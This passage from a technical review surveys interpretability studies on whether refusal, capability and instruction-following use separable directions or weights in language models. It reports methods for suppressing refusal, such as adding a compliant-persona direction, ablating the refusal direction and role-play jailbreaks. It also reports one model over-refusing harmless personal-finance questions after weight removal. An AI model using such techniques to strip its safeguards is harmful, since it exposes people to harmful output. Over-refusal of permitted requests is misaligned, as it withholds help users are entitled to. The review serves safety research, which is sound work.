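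However, a high separability index doesn't prove that a model uses the direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted linear probes to read people's birth years from the activations of Llama 2 7B. They tested each probe's direction by replacing one person's reading along it with another's, then checking whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. With the probe that fitted the data best, the error on this test was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the data less well, but its direction reduced the error to 7.1.

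The unpenalised probe failed because, for each principal component of the activations, it sets

weight = covariance with the target / variance

Dividing by a tiny variance turns a weak chance correlation into a large weight. In both networks that Emneby and colleagues tested, the directions that controlled the output had far more variance than those that didn't. A low-variance direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts therefore needs an intervention test before anyone calls it a safety mechanism. The refusal direction has passed such tests in many models.

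### Nearly perpendicular directions that affect each other

Low overlap can mislead too. Suppose that a later layer computes the strength of a refusal as

refusal = max(0, *r* − *c*)

where *r* is the activation's reading along one direction, for refusal, and *c* is its reading along a perpendicular one, for compliance. With *r* = 3 and *c* = 0, the result is 3. Raising *c* to 3 reduces the result to 0 without changing *r*. The cosine between the directions is 0, but one completely cancels the other's effect.

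Zhong and Li (2026) argue in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that something similar happens in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They estimated a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under contrasting instructions about how the model should behave. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama (an angle of 100 degrees) and −0.28 in Qwen (106 degrees). Cosines with a random direction were below 0.045 in absolute value, so the persona and refusal directions are related, but only weakly.

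Adding the persona direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. Much of the drop came from broken output rather than compliance. In Llama, 56% of the answers were degenerate, meaning mostly incoherent, and 42% were neither degenerate nor refusals.

The persona direction could simply be cancelling the refusal direction even without a cosine near −1, which Zhong and Li argue cancellation would require. At a cosine of −0.18, a push of length 10 still lowers the refusal reading by 1.8. Adding the refusal direction back at later layers is a better test of cancellation. In Llama, this restored refusals to at most 65.5%, so cancellation is probably not the whole explanation. In Qwen, it restored them to the original level, which fits simple cancellation.

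Removing the persona component after adding it returned refusals in Llama to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. This is limited evidence, because removing the component at the layer where it was added mostly undoes the intervention. Removing it two layers later restored 85.9% of refusals, and four layers later 49.8%, which suggests that the layers in between had already acted on it. The study is good evidence that a persona direction can suppress refusal despite a small cosine, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, when nobody adds the direction.

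In the study of emergent misalignment described earlier, Nadaf also tested whether a geometrically distinct direction can be removed selectively. One set of prompts contrasted a misaligned assistant with an aligned one. Another kept the assistant helpful and varied whether it quoted a villain or a neutral character. When Nadaf projected the directions for depicting a bad character out of the direction for being misaligned, about 99% of the misalignment direction remained, so the two barely overlapped.

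Nadaf then stopped some of the model's weights from writing along this remaining direction. If being misaligned and depicting a villain were functionally separate, this edit should have reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers more than its ability to depict a bad character. Instead, the preference score fell by 0.23 and the depiction score by 0.46. The difference, −0.23, had an interval from −0.84 to +0.35, so the edit did not detectably reduce the preference more than the ability.

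This null result is weak evidence of entanglement. The test used only 75 distinct prompts for the first score and 24 items for the second, and Nadaf calls it the least powerful of three related tests. Another removal in the same experiment was selective. Taking out the main direction for depicting a bad character lowered that ability by 0.80 and the preference for misaligned answers by only 0.05. A double dissociation would also require a removal that lowered the preference while largely sparing the ability, which the experiment did not show.

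### Dominant directions or small causal ones

Four disagreements remain even when we treat the measurements separately. One is whether the directions that hold most of the energy are the right place to look for safety. The worked example doesn't affect Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that the strongest directions of safety training also serve other learning, or the finding that one direction controls most refusals in many chat models. It shows only that high overlap doesn't rule out a safety direction.

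Recent tests provide some general evidence against relying on dominant directions. Principal components did worse than most other methods at detecting and steering concepts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research.

A useful experiment would be to remove the refusal direction from a model's activations and recompute the overlap between harmful and harmless prompts. If the model stopped refusing but the overlap hardly changed, the overlap would be insensitive to what controls refusal. The experiment would also need a control that removes unrelated directions with the same share of the energy. Nadaf's main removal experiment matched the number of dimensions but not the energy.

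### Weights or activations

A single direction in the activations can depend on many directions in the weights. Suppose the reading along the refusal direction is

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

where the *w*'s are weights and the *x*'s describe the prompt. For a prompt with *x* = (1, 0), only *w*₁ affects the reading, and for one with *x* = (0, 1), only *w*₂ does. Training on these two prompts would change perpendicular weight directions to produce the same change in the activations. In a real model the reading depends on millions of weights, many of them in earlier layers.

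Nadaf's experiments show that an intervention that works on activations can fail badly when translated directly to weights. Removing the persona subspace during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment when done in the activations but not when done in the weight changes. Nadaf also subtracted the persona component, about 0.3% of each update's size, from the finished updates of three misaligned models, but this gave no selective protection. All these weight edits relied on the assumption that the relevant weights write directly into the subspace, which ignores the layers before them.

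A different set of weight directions had more effect. Nadaf took these from the misaligned models' weight updates and prevented a new round of fine-tuning from changing the weights along them. This reduced the preference for misaligned answers 3.6 times as much as blocking random directions did, although the result had borderline statistical significance. The constraint also removed most of the model's ability to depict a bad character.

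Both main claims hold if each is limited to the space in which researchers tested it. Finished models have activation directions that control refusal, and developers cannot protect refusal by filtering weight updates through the main directions of earlier safety training. To connect the two findings, researchers could calculate the gradient of the refusal reading with respect to the weights for many prompts, which would show the small weight change that alters the reading most. Nadaf proposed the same calculation for the persona subspace but did not carry it out.

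If the gradients for different prompts fell in a small shared subspace, researchers could train a model on mathematics and harmful examples, then delete the part of the update that lies in that subspace. If the model became less harmful but kept most of its mathematical ability, they would have found a safety subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues missed. If the gradients were mostly perpendicular to each other, such a small, fixed subspace would be unlikely to exist.

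### Refusal alone or safety in a wider sense

Papers on both sides use "safety" to describe results that are mostly about refusal. Arditi and colleagues measured whether models decline harmful requests, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how harmful the models' answers were, and Sharma and colleagues compared only different kinds of refusal.

The best-supported claim is that refusal can be separated from knowledge and mathematics by intervening on activations. The evidence contradicts the claim that safety as a whole has one direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that recognising harm and declining to help have different directions with different effects, and the persona studies add a third influence on how safely a model behaves. The opposite claim, that safety as a whole is entangled with capability, goes beyond the evidence because none of these studies tested all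 these parts of safety against a range of skills.

Settling this would take one large removal experiment in one model. Researchers would remove the directions for refusal, harm recognition, persona, mathematics and factual recall one at a time, choosing mathematics and recall directions with similar energy to the safety ones. After each removal they would measure all five behaviours, including whether the model gives misaligned answers to harmless questions. If removing any one safety direction impaired all the safety behaviours but left the skills intact, the model would have a common safety mechanism. If each removal affected only the corresponding behaviour, the model would have several separate safety mechanisms.

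### Linear subspaces or sparse sets of weights

In their weight experiments, Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* looked for individual weights instead, and found that removing at most about 0.001% of them greatly reduced harmful answers with little loss in most other abilities.

Singular value decomposition may need many directions to describe a change to only a few weights. Suppose training changes 100 weights in a table of 4,096 by 4,096, all by the same amount, with no two in the same row or column. The decomposition then needs 100 equally strong directions to describe the change, so none dominates. Conversely, an update with only one direction can slightly change all 16.8 million weights in the table. A search designed to find one of these patterns can easily miss the other.

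The two findings are therefore compatible. They also concern somewhat different behaviours, since the sparse weights help a model produce harmful answers and the safety updates teach it to refuse. A direct comparison would repeat Ponkshe and colleagues' deletion test on the mixed update, but reverse only the changes to the sparse weights. The control would reverse changes of the same total size in an equal number of other weights. If harmfulness fell and the gain in mathematics remained, the harmful part of the new learning would be separable, but in a form that a search for linear subspaces is poorly suited to find.

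## Where instruction-following fits

Most studies of separate directions compare safety with capability and leave out instruction-following. One difficulty is that the term covers three things. A model understands an instruction if its activations represent what the prompt asks for. It is disposed to comply if it then tries to do what the prompt asks, instead of declining or continuing the text in some other way. It acts as an assistant if it answers in the character that post-training gives it, usually a helpful AI system.

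A model can understand a request, comply with it, or stay in the assistant's character without doing all three. A base model that reads "List three fruits" may continue with "List three vegetables", as if writing a worksheet, even if its activations represent the request. A chat model that declines to explain bomb-making has understood the request and stayed in character, but it has not complied. A chat model told to talk like a pirate complies by leaving the assistant's character. A direction for one of these behaviors may therefore not work for the others.

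### Directions for particular instructions

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, estimated a separate direction for each instruction. They defined an instruction narrowly, as a constraint on the output that can be added to any request, such as "answer in JSON" or "use at most three sentences". This definition separates instruction-following from the knowledge needed to answer. For each instruction, they ran the same requests with and without it and averaged the differences in activation at the last token.

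They then steered four small chat models on prompts that lacked the instruction, adding enough of the instruction's direction to raise the reading to the level usually seen when the instruction is present. For format instructions, the steered models met the constraint about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. When the prompt contained the instruction, the models already met it 60 to 90% of the time, and steering clearly helped two of the four.

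These directions seem to represent what the instruction asks for, not a willingness to do it. The direction for answering in German makes common German words such as "die" and "im" more likely, and the direction for JSON does the same for opening brackets. Directions from chat models also worked in the corresponding base models, so base models can already turn these directions into the right kind of text.

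In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked for a more general direction that separates prompts whose instructions the model will follow from those where it will fail. They found one that worked on new tasks but predicted success little better than chance on new types of instruction. It was also more closely tied to the prompt's phrasing than to the task's difficulty. This counts against a global instruction-following direction. It is weaker evidence about the model's willingness to comply, because a model can try to avoid a forbidden word and still use it.

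Later work has moved further from the idea of a single direction. *SAIF* (2025), for example, uses sparse autoencoders to look for the separate features that make up an instruction.

### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of the open OLMo 2 models: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after preference optimisation. The main tasks came in pairs that used the same query with different instructions. For example, given an animal, the model had to state either its typical colour or whether it can fly.

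To find where a model stores the instruction, researchers ran the full prompt and saved the activation at the instruction's last token. Then they ran the query with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction, and replaced the filler's activation with the saved one. At a few layers, this swap moved the correct answer well up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model therefore forms a summary of the instruction before it reads the query.

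A linear probe on these summaries could identify the instructed task with over 98% accuracy on varied phrasings. The probe worked on both base and post-trained models, so the separation between instructions exists before post-training. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that post-training teaches the model to use the summary to select which attention heads process the query. This would resemble Laubrock's finding that post-training connected an existing representation of truth to the model's answers.

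The evidence for this second claim is weaker. In the smallest models, the summary of an instruction to give an antonym had its largest effects through certain combinations of layers. Before post-training, these combinations usually included one of the first two layers, and afterwards they usually included one of the last two. This is consistent with a new connection to the output, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced the attention heads only in models with 1 billion parameters.

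They also found that replacing the activations at two layers together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. An experiment that removes an instruction's direction from one layer at a time could therefore understate how much the model depends on it, and make instruction-following look more separate from other behaviours than it is.

### Instruction training and reasoning training in the weights

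In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-following directly with capability. They computed the weight updates of a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned model built from the same base. The main subspaces of the two updates had a similarity below 0.1 in every layer and module they examined. Huang and colleagues read this as a sign that the two abilities interfere little with each other.

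Whether 0.1 is low depends on the number of directions compared. Two random 40-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of only about 0.01. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the two kinds of training, because an instruction-tuned model's update normally includes whatever safety and capability training its developer mixed in.

Huang and colleagues warn that a model can lose behaviours even when the updates it combines are nearly perpendicular. Reasoning models write special markers around their reasoning, and a model that combines the two updates may fail to write the closing marker. Its reasoning then continues into the answer and can break an instruction such as a length limit.

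The remedy is to remove the part of the instruction update that responds to activations at the markers. Suppose one component of the update responds to inputs along *v* = (1, 0), and the activation at a marker is (0.6, 0.8), so the component's response is their dot product, 0.6. Subtracting the part of *v* that lies along the marker's activation leaves (0.64, −0.48), which does not respond to the marker but keeps 64% of *v*'s squared length. With this correction and a further step that strengthened the parts of the update most relevant to instructions, the combined model followed instructions better and kept its reasoning ability. The separation between the two behaviours therefore depended partly on which inputs trigger an update, and comparing only the directions an update writes to would miss this.

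### The assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies the third sense of instruction-following, acting as an assistant. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions in up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The assistant axis is the average activation when the model answers as itself, minus the average over the roles it fully played. It roughly matches the direction along which the roles vary most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model.

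Moving activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. When asked to act as a debugger and give its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Moving them towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a role to get past a model's refusals. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the models mostly gave harmless answers instead.

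The axis is therefore related to safety but isn't the same as a refusal direction. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and then made a harmful request, the role's position on the axis accounted for 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

Much of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues took it from two chat models and added it to the corresponding base models, the base models completed phrases such as "My job is to" with more text about supportive professions such as therapist and consultant. Other associations, such as being an AI, presumably formed during post-training.

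Lu and colleagues also tested a way to keep a model in character. If *v* is the axis and *τ* a minimum reading, they replaced each activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0) *v*

With *τ* = 5, a reading of 2 rises to 5 and a reading of 7 stays at 7. In Qwen and Llama, this method reduced harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60%, with little or no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

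This experiment comes close to covering safety, capability and instruction-following together, but two things made a favourable result more likely. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and reported the one with the best trade-off. They also found that practical and technical requests keep a model near the assistant end of the axis, so the intervention probably changes little on benchmark questions. Removing the axis altogether would be a stricter test of whether instruction-following depends on it.

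### What carries over from the base model

The results so far suggest that base models already represent instructions and something like an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question for four other properties, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Property | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The layers and tokens that affect true-or-false answers | Nearly identical locations, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher in Llama |
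| Truthfulness | The direction between false and true statements | Carries over |
| Refusal | The refusal direction | Mostly does not carry over |
| Confidence | "Entropy neurons", which change how sure the model is but not which token it ranks first | Largely the same neurons, so they do not explain the change in confidence |

For knowledge, the base model's activations still worked when Du and colleagues inserted them into the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had kept the old knowledge representations and added new ones. The base model's truthfulness direction worked about as well as the post-trained model's own, both for detecting true statements and for changing the answer.

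The results for the refusal direction were different. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction lowered this to 1%, while removing the base model's lowered it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%.

Two caveats apply. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" may represent harmful topics more than the act of refusing. The direction also partly transferred to another post-trained version, which a different developer had trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Adding the direction made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing it did not change the 99% refusal rate on harmful ones. How much of the refusal direction is new may therefore depend on how the model was trained.

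Du and colleagues left instruction-following for later work because they found it hard to define and hard to test in a base model.

### How post-training moves other concepts

Post-training can also change how a concept's direction lies relative to the safety direction, even if nobody meant to train that concept. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, measured this in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. Their directions include one for mind attribution, the tendency to credit animals, machines and natural objects with thoughts and feelings, and one for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone believes or intends.

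Averaged over the layers, the angle between the safety and mind-attribution directions widened from 100 degrees in the base model to 110 in the tuned one. The angle between safety and theory of mind stayed at 86 degrees. Prompts about physical rather than mental properties of the same subjects, such as their durability, showed no significant shift, so the subjects themselves do not explain the change.

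A shift of 10 degrees is small but can matter for interventions. At 100 degrees, removing the safety direction takes away 3% of the mind-attribution direction's squared length, and at 110 degrees it takes away 12%. In three chat models, removing the refusal direction raised the average rating of animals' minds from 4.0 to 5.6 on a scale of 0 to 10, closer to the human average of 6.25. Scores on theory-of-mind tests changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, and general knowledge did not change.

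Kim and colleagues attribute the rotation to safety training, but their comparison covers all of post-training, so learning to act as an assistant could also have contributed. The safety direction may have moved rather than the mind-attribution direction, which is plausible given how much the refusal direction changed in Du and colleagues' study. The significance test also treats the 32 layers as independent observations, although each layer passes on most of what it receives, so the result is less certain than reported.

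### Whether refusal is the opposite of compliance

If refusal were simply the opposite of compliance, one line would represent both, with refusing at one end and complying at the other. The usual estimate of the refusal direction cannot test this. It is the difference between two averages, so reversing it gives a "compliance direction" whose cosine with the refusal direction is −1 by construction.

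A proper test needs a third, neutral point, such as the average activation on text that makes no request. Suppose the average activation is (2, 2) when the model complies and (5, 6) when it refuses. If the neutral average is (3.5, 4), halfway between them, then refusing and complying move the activation in opposite directions from neutral. If the neutral average is (5, 2), refusing moves it by (0, 4) and complying by (−3, 0), which are perpendicular. The model would then have separate signals for refusing and complying, and both could be absent.

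Zhong and Li ran the closest existing test, comparing the directions for a compliant persona and for refusal in two models. The two directions were only weakly opposed, with a cosine similarity far from the −1 of exact opposites. Both were also within 8 degrees of perpendicular to the assistant axis. Refusing, being compliant and acting as an assistant therefore have three mostly distinct directions in these models. However, the persona direction comes from instructions to be a compliant character, which may differ from the decision to comply with a particular request.

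Comparisons between kinds of refusal are also evidence against a single refusal direction. Son and colleagues found that the directions for refusing out of ignorance and refusing for safety only partly overlap, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports larger differences between categories of refusal in Gemma. If all refusals shared one direction, the measured directions would differ only by estimation error.

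The idea works better as a description of the output. Adding almost any of those category directions makes a model refuse, and at the start of an answer the model has to either refuse or comply. Several internal signals could contribute to that one choice.

A model can also refuse because it was instructed to. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 7B with its refusal direction ablated gave far fewer harmful answers when its system prompt contained safety guidelines. One explanation is that the model was still following the guidelines as instructions. If so, some of its safety comes from instruction-following, and ablating the refusal direction alone would not remove it.

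### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures the directions left by safety, capability and instruction-following training in one model and then removes each in turn. Ponkshe and colleagues compared safety with mathematics, Huang and colleagues compared instruction-following with reasoning, and Lu and colleagues measured all three kinds of behaviour but changed only one direction. Combining results from different models is risky, because even two post-trained versions of Llama responded very differently when Du and colleagues added the base model's refusal direction.

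Researchers could use the published training data for Olmo 3 to compare safety, capability and instruction-following training directly. They could train three copies of one checkpoint, each on one of these kinds of data with the same number of examples, and compare how the weights and activations change. They would need to score understanding, willingness to comply and assistant character separately.

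Researchers would also need to vary the order of training. Son and colleagues found that general capability fell substantially when they taught models to refuse unsafe requests first and questions they couldn't answer second, while the reverse order preserved it. Safety training may also depend on earlier instruction training, because a model can't refuse a request until it treats the prompt as one. In that case, the update from safety training a base model would include some instruction-following, and measuring how much would require a second run on a model that already follows instructions.

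## Whether training on several objectives causes the separation

Separate directions in a finished model could come from the training objectives, the training data, the network's design, or structure left over from pretraining. Joint training on several objectives is a plausible cause, because a network may have to represent objectives separately when they conflict. Experiments on small networks support part of this idea. In full-sized language models, some kinds of separation increase during post-training, but no study has isolated the reason.

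### Why joint training could separate behaviours or merge them

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. If two objectives have gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂, a small step of size η on objective 2 changes the loss on objective 1 by about

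change in loss 1 ≈ −η (*g*₁ · *g*₂)

A positive dot product means that training on one objective also helps the other. A negative one means that the objectives interfere.

For a single weight matrix, the dot product splits into two parts. Let *x* be the activation that enters the matrix, and let *e* be the error signal, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Then

*g*₁ · *g*₂ = (*e*₁ · *e*₂) × (*x*₁ · *x*₂)

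Suppose one prompt asks how to make a bomb and another asks how to make a bath bomb, and their activations have length one and a cosine of 0.8. The model should refuse the first and answer the second, so their error signals are opposite and *e*₁ · *e*₂ = −1. A step that lowers the loss on the bath bomb prompt by η then raises the loss on the bomb prompt by 0.8η. If the cosine were 0.1, the increase would be only 0.1η. Training also changes the earlier layers, where the opposite error signals push the activations apart along the direction that determines the refusal output. Training a model to respond in opposite ways to similar prompts therefore tends to create a direction that distinguishes them.

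When the objectives agree, the same formula favours reuse. A mathematical explanation and a polite refusal both need grammatical English, so their error signals partly match, and overlapping activations let each training step improve both. This argument predicts a separate direction for harmful requests, because many harmless requests resemble them but need the opposite response. It gives less reason to expect safety and mathematics to separate, because few mathematics problems look like dangerous requests. The formula describes only one small training step in one matrix, though, so the prediction needs testing.

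### What small networks separate

*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that training on several objectives can cause separation. Training simple feedforward networks on several tasks produced abstract representations, which machine-learning researchers call disentangled. In an abstract representation, a variable is encoded the same way whatever values the other variables take. For example, a classifier that learns to tell red squares from blue squares will also tell red circles from blue circles. These representations appeared with both supervised and reinforcement learning, and they let the networks learn new tasks from few examples.

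This result concerns the variables behind the tasks, such as colour and shape, not the tasks themselves. A network that picks out red squares in one task and blue circles in another may develop one direction for colour and one for shape, and use both directions in each task. By analogy, joint post-training could separate harmfulness, topic and requested format without giving safety and instruction-following their own subspaces.

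Separation does not require several objectives either. Shai and colleagues trained transformers only on next-token prediction, and the models still represented five hidden processes in perpendicular subspaces. Each token combined the outputs of all five processes, so nothing in the data marked them as separate.

Tracking each process separately loses no information as long as the processes are independent given the observed tokens. Shai and colleagues also trained networks on data that broke this condition, so that separate tracking made predictions worse. The networks still learned the separate representation first and only gradually added the missing dimensions. Transformers therefore seem to have some bias towards separating processes, even when this makes their predictions less accurate. In post-training data, however, whether a request is harmful is closely linked to whether the right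 answer is a refusal, so the theory gives less reason to expect a clean split between these two than between, say, harmfulness and answer format.

In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, a study of how adults learn languages, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) directly compared separate and joint training. They trained three small transformers of the same design on an artificial language: one to predict the next word, one to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and one to do both. To compare two models, they recorded which sentences had similar activations in each and correlated the two patterns.

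| Models compared | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only and judgment only | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Joint and judgment only | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Joint and prediction only | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Training on each objective alone produced very different arrangements of activations, and the joint model's arrangement resembled both. The joint model also did well at both tasks, writing grammatical sentences 96% of the time, compared with 91% for the prediction model, and judging grammar with 97% accuracy, compared with 100% for the judgment model.

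These correlations cover whole layers, so they cannot show whether the joint model keeps the two abilities in separate subspaces or uses one subspace for both. Yang and colleagues also point out that the models differed in their inputs and supervision as well as in their objectives.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one network

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) made a similar comparison for safety, but in reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, they trained 54 reward models based on small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. A third learned only from comparisons about helpfulness, a third only from those about harmlessness, and a third from both.

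Averaged over the 17 helpfulness tasks, the joint model was only about one percentage point less accurate than the helpfulness model. A second measure overstates the interference from joint training. Of the test items that at least one single-objective model got right, the joint model got right only 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. But in one test, where the worse answer is built to look helpful, the harmlessness model was right 65% of the time, the helpfulness model 23% and the joint model 22%, so a joint model identical to the helpfulness model would also score badly on this measure.

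Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the neurons responsible for each objective by selecting the 10% that were most active on each kind of data. (A neuron is a single number that the network computes on the way to its output.) Removing the harmlessness neurons from the harmlessness model lowered its score on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly improved its helpfulness scores. Removing the helpfulness neurons from the helpfulness model lowered its score on helpfulness tasks by 7 points. This resembles a double dissociation, but the neurons were removed from different models, so the results do not show that the objectives are separate within a single model.

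The two lists shared nearly half of their neurons, while two random lists of this size would share a tenth. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations into the joint model, activations from the helpfulness model and the harmlessness model shifted its scores in opposite directions. They conclude that the objectives compete for the same neurons.

This is good evidence of shared components but weak evidence about directions, because two directions can use the same neurons equally and still be perpendicular, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. All models of a given size also started from the same pretrained network, so neurons that are active on almost any text would appear on both lists.

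### Training that ties two behaviours together

Training can also link behaviours that were independent before. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) first trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on documents about an invented character with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. They then trained the models on only one of the traits, such as the rubber-duck style.

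The unpractised trait appeared in no answers after either stage alone, but in 23 to 93% of answers after both, across three characters and both models. A model that had practised only the rubber-duck style began advising users to let their friendships drift away.

The link was fairly specific. When Qwen3.5-9B practised a similar trait that the documents did not describe, the unpractised trait appeared in at most 10% of answers. Links could also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. A model that then practised the rubber-duck style recommended whisky 64% of the time, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky.

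After the first stage, both traits were at or near zero, so an ordinary behavioural test would not have shown the link. Checking for separation at only one stage may therefore miss a connection that later training reveals. Post-training also presents helpfulness and refusal as traits of one assistant. If models link these traits as they linked Ducky's, joint training could entangle them, but Hahm and colleagues did not test this.

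### The weights that produce harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues give the most detailed evidence from full-sized chat models in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They estimated how much each weight contributes to writing harmful answers, excluded the weights also needed for ordinary tasks, and set the most important remaining ones to zero. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models.

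Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced harmful answers by removing about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. The effect held when they used jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's refusals, and when they also disabled refusal, so the models were not just refusing more often. With refusal disabled, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. Across five other kinds of jailbreak, harmfulness fell by 32% to more than 99%, depending on the model and the jailbreak. Removing the same number of next-ranked weights had a smaller effect.

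The weights also seem to contribute to many kinds of harmful output. Removing the weights that the researchers had identified using only malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

Scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding changed little. Instruction-following scores fell the most, partly because the models became more cautious. Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions but often apologised first. Harmful generation therefore seems harder to separate from complying with requests than from knowing facts.

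To check whether the method would separate any ability, Orgad and colleagues applied it to factual knowledge, using trivia questions. Removing the weights it identified lowered factual accuracy and harmfulness together, roughly in proportion, in all three models, so the method does not automatically produce separability.

Removing the harm weights leaves knowledge mostly intact, but removing the knowledge weights also damages harmful generation, so the two removals do not show a double dissociation. The simplest interpretation is that harmful answers depend on general knowledge plus a small component that ordinary answers mostly don't require.

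The researchers could remove either the weights for writing harmful answers or the weights for refusing to write them, and the other behaviour still worked. To see this, they had to write the start of the model's answer, because otherwise it refused nearly everything. Models without the harm weights could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, but removing the refusal weights also impaired recognition and explanation. In Llama, the researchers found no way to remove recognition of harm without damaging the model's language in general.

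### When the separation appears

Orgad and colleagues also asked whether safety training creates this separation. They repeated the removal at many strengths on models from different stages of training, and recorded the most they could reduce harmfulness for a given loss of accuracy on trivia questions. The table shows the results under a jailbreak, with refusal left in place or disabled.

| Model | Refusal in place, up to 5 points lost | Refusal disabled, up to 5 points lost | Refusal disabled, up to 10 points lost |
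|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after main pretraining | 37% | not tested | not tested |
| … after midtraining | 46% | not tested | not tested |
| … after long-context training | 70% | not tested | not tested |
| … after supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% | 39% |
| … after preference optimisation | 98% | 83% | 94% |
| … after reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92% | 82% | 97% |
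| Mistral 7B Instruct | 66% | 12% | 40% |

With refusal in place, separation improves steadily, starting before post-training. Part of this improvement comes from refusal, because removing the harm weights makes the later models refuse more. With refusal disabled, the large increase in separation comes at preference optimisation. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training first adds a gate that triggers refusal of harmful requests, then concentrates harmful generation in fewer, more separable weights.

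Mistral 7B Instruct was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. Once refusal is disabled, it shows almost no separation when the loss of accuracy is kept small, which suggests that instruction training is not enough to cause the separation. Olmo after supervised fine-tuning shows about as little separation as Mistral at the 10-point limit, although developers usually include safety examples at that stage.

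The 10-point limit is loose. Olmo answered only 44% of the trivia questions correctly after preference optimisation, so a 10-point drop would be nearly a quarter of its accuracy. The jump is still clear under the stricter 5-point limit.

A separate analysis followed the activation directions for seven kinds of harm through 39 checkpoints of the same Olmo model and found a different turning point. The arrangement of the directions was fairly stable from early in pretraining. Their largest shift around post-training came with supervised fine-tuning, affected all seven kinds at once, and mostly persisted. This timeline is compatible with the one from the weight experiments, because those tracked how the model writes harmful answers rather than how it represents harmful requests.

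These results are the best evidence that post-training increases separation, but they do not identify the cause. Preference optimisation changed both the training method and the data, in a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The data also covered more than safety. In the Think version of this Olmo model, only 6% of the preference pairs were safety examples. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a harmful behaviour that emerged during preference optimisation in the earlier OLMo 2 family.

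Model size also matters, and safety training evidently isn't enough to produce separation in a small model. Among the Qwen 2.5 chat models, Orgad and colleagues found no separation at 1.5 billion parameters, separation with a significant loss of usefulness at 7 billion, and the cleanest separation at 14 and 32 billion.

### Three ways of teaching refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026), a more controlled study, used three training methods to teach refusal to each of three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. In plain fine-tuning, the model imitated good answers. In fine-tuning with reasoning, it imitated answers that first explain why a request is safe or harmful. Preference training used ORPO, which combines imitation with a penalty for favouring the worse of two answers.

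The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to adversarial prompts, and how often it refused harmless requests that only sound risky.

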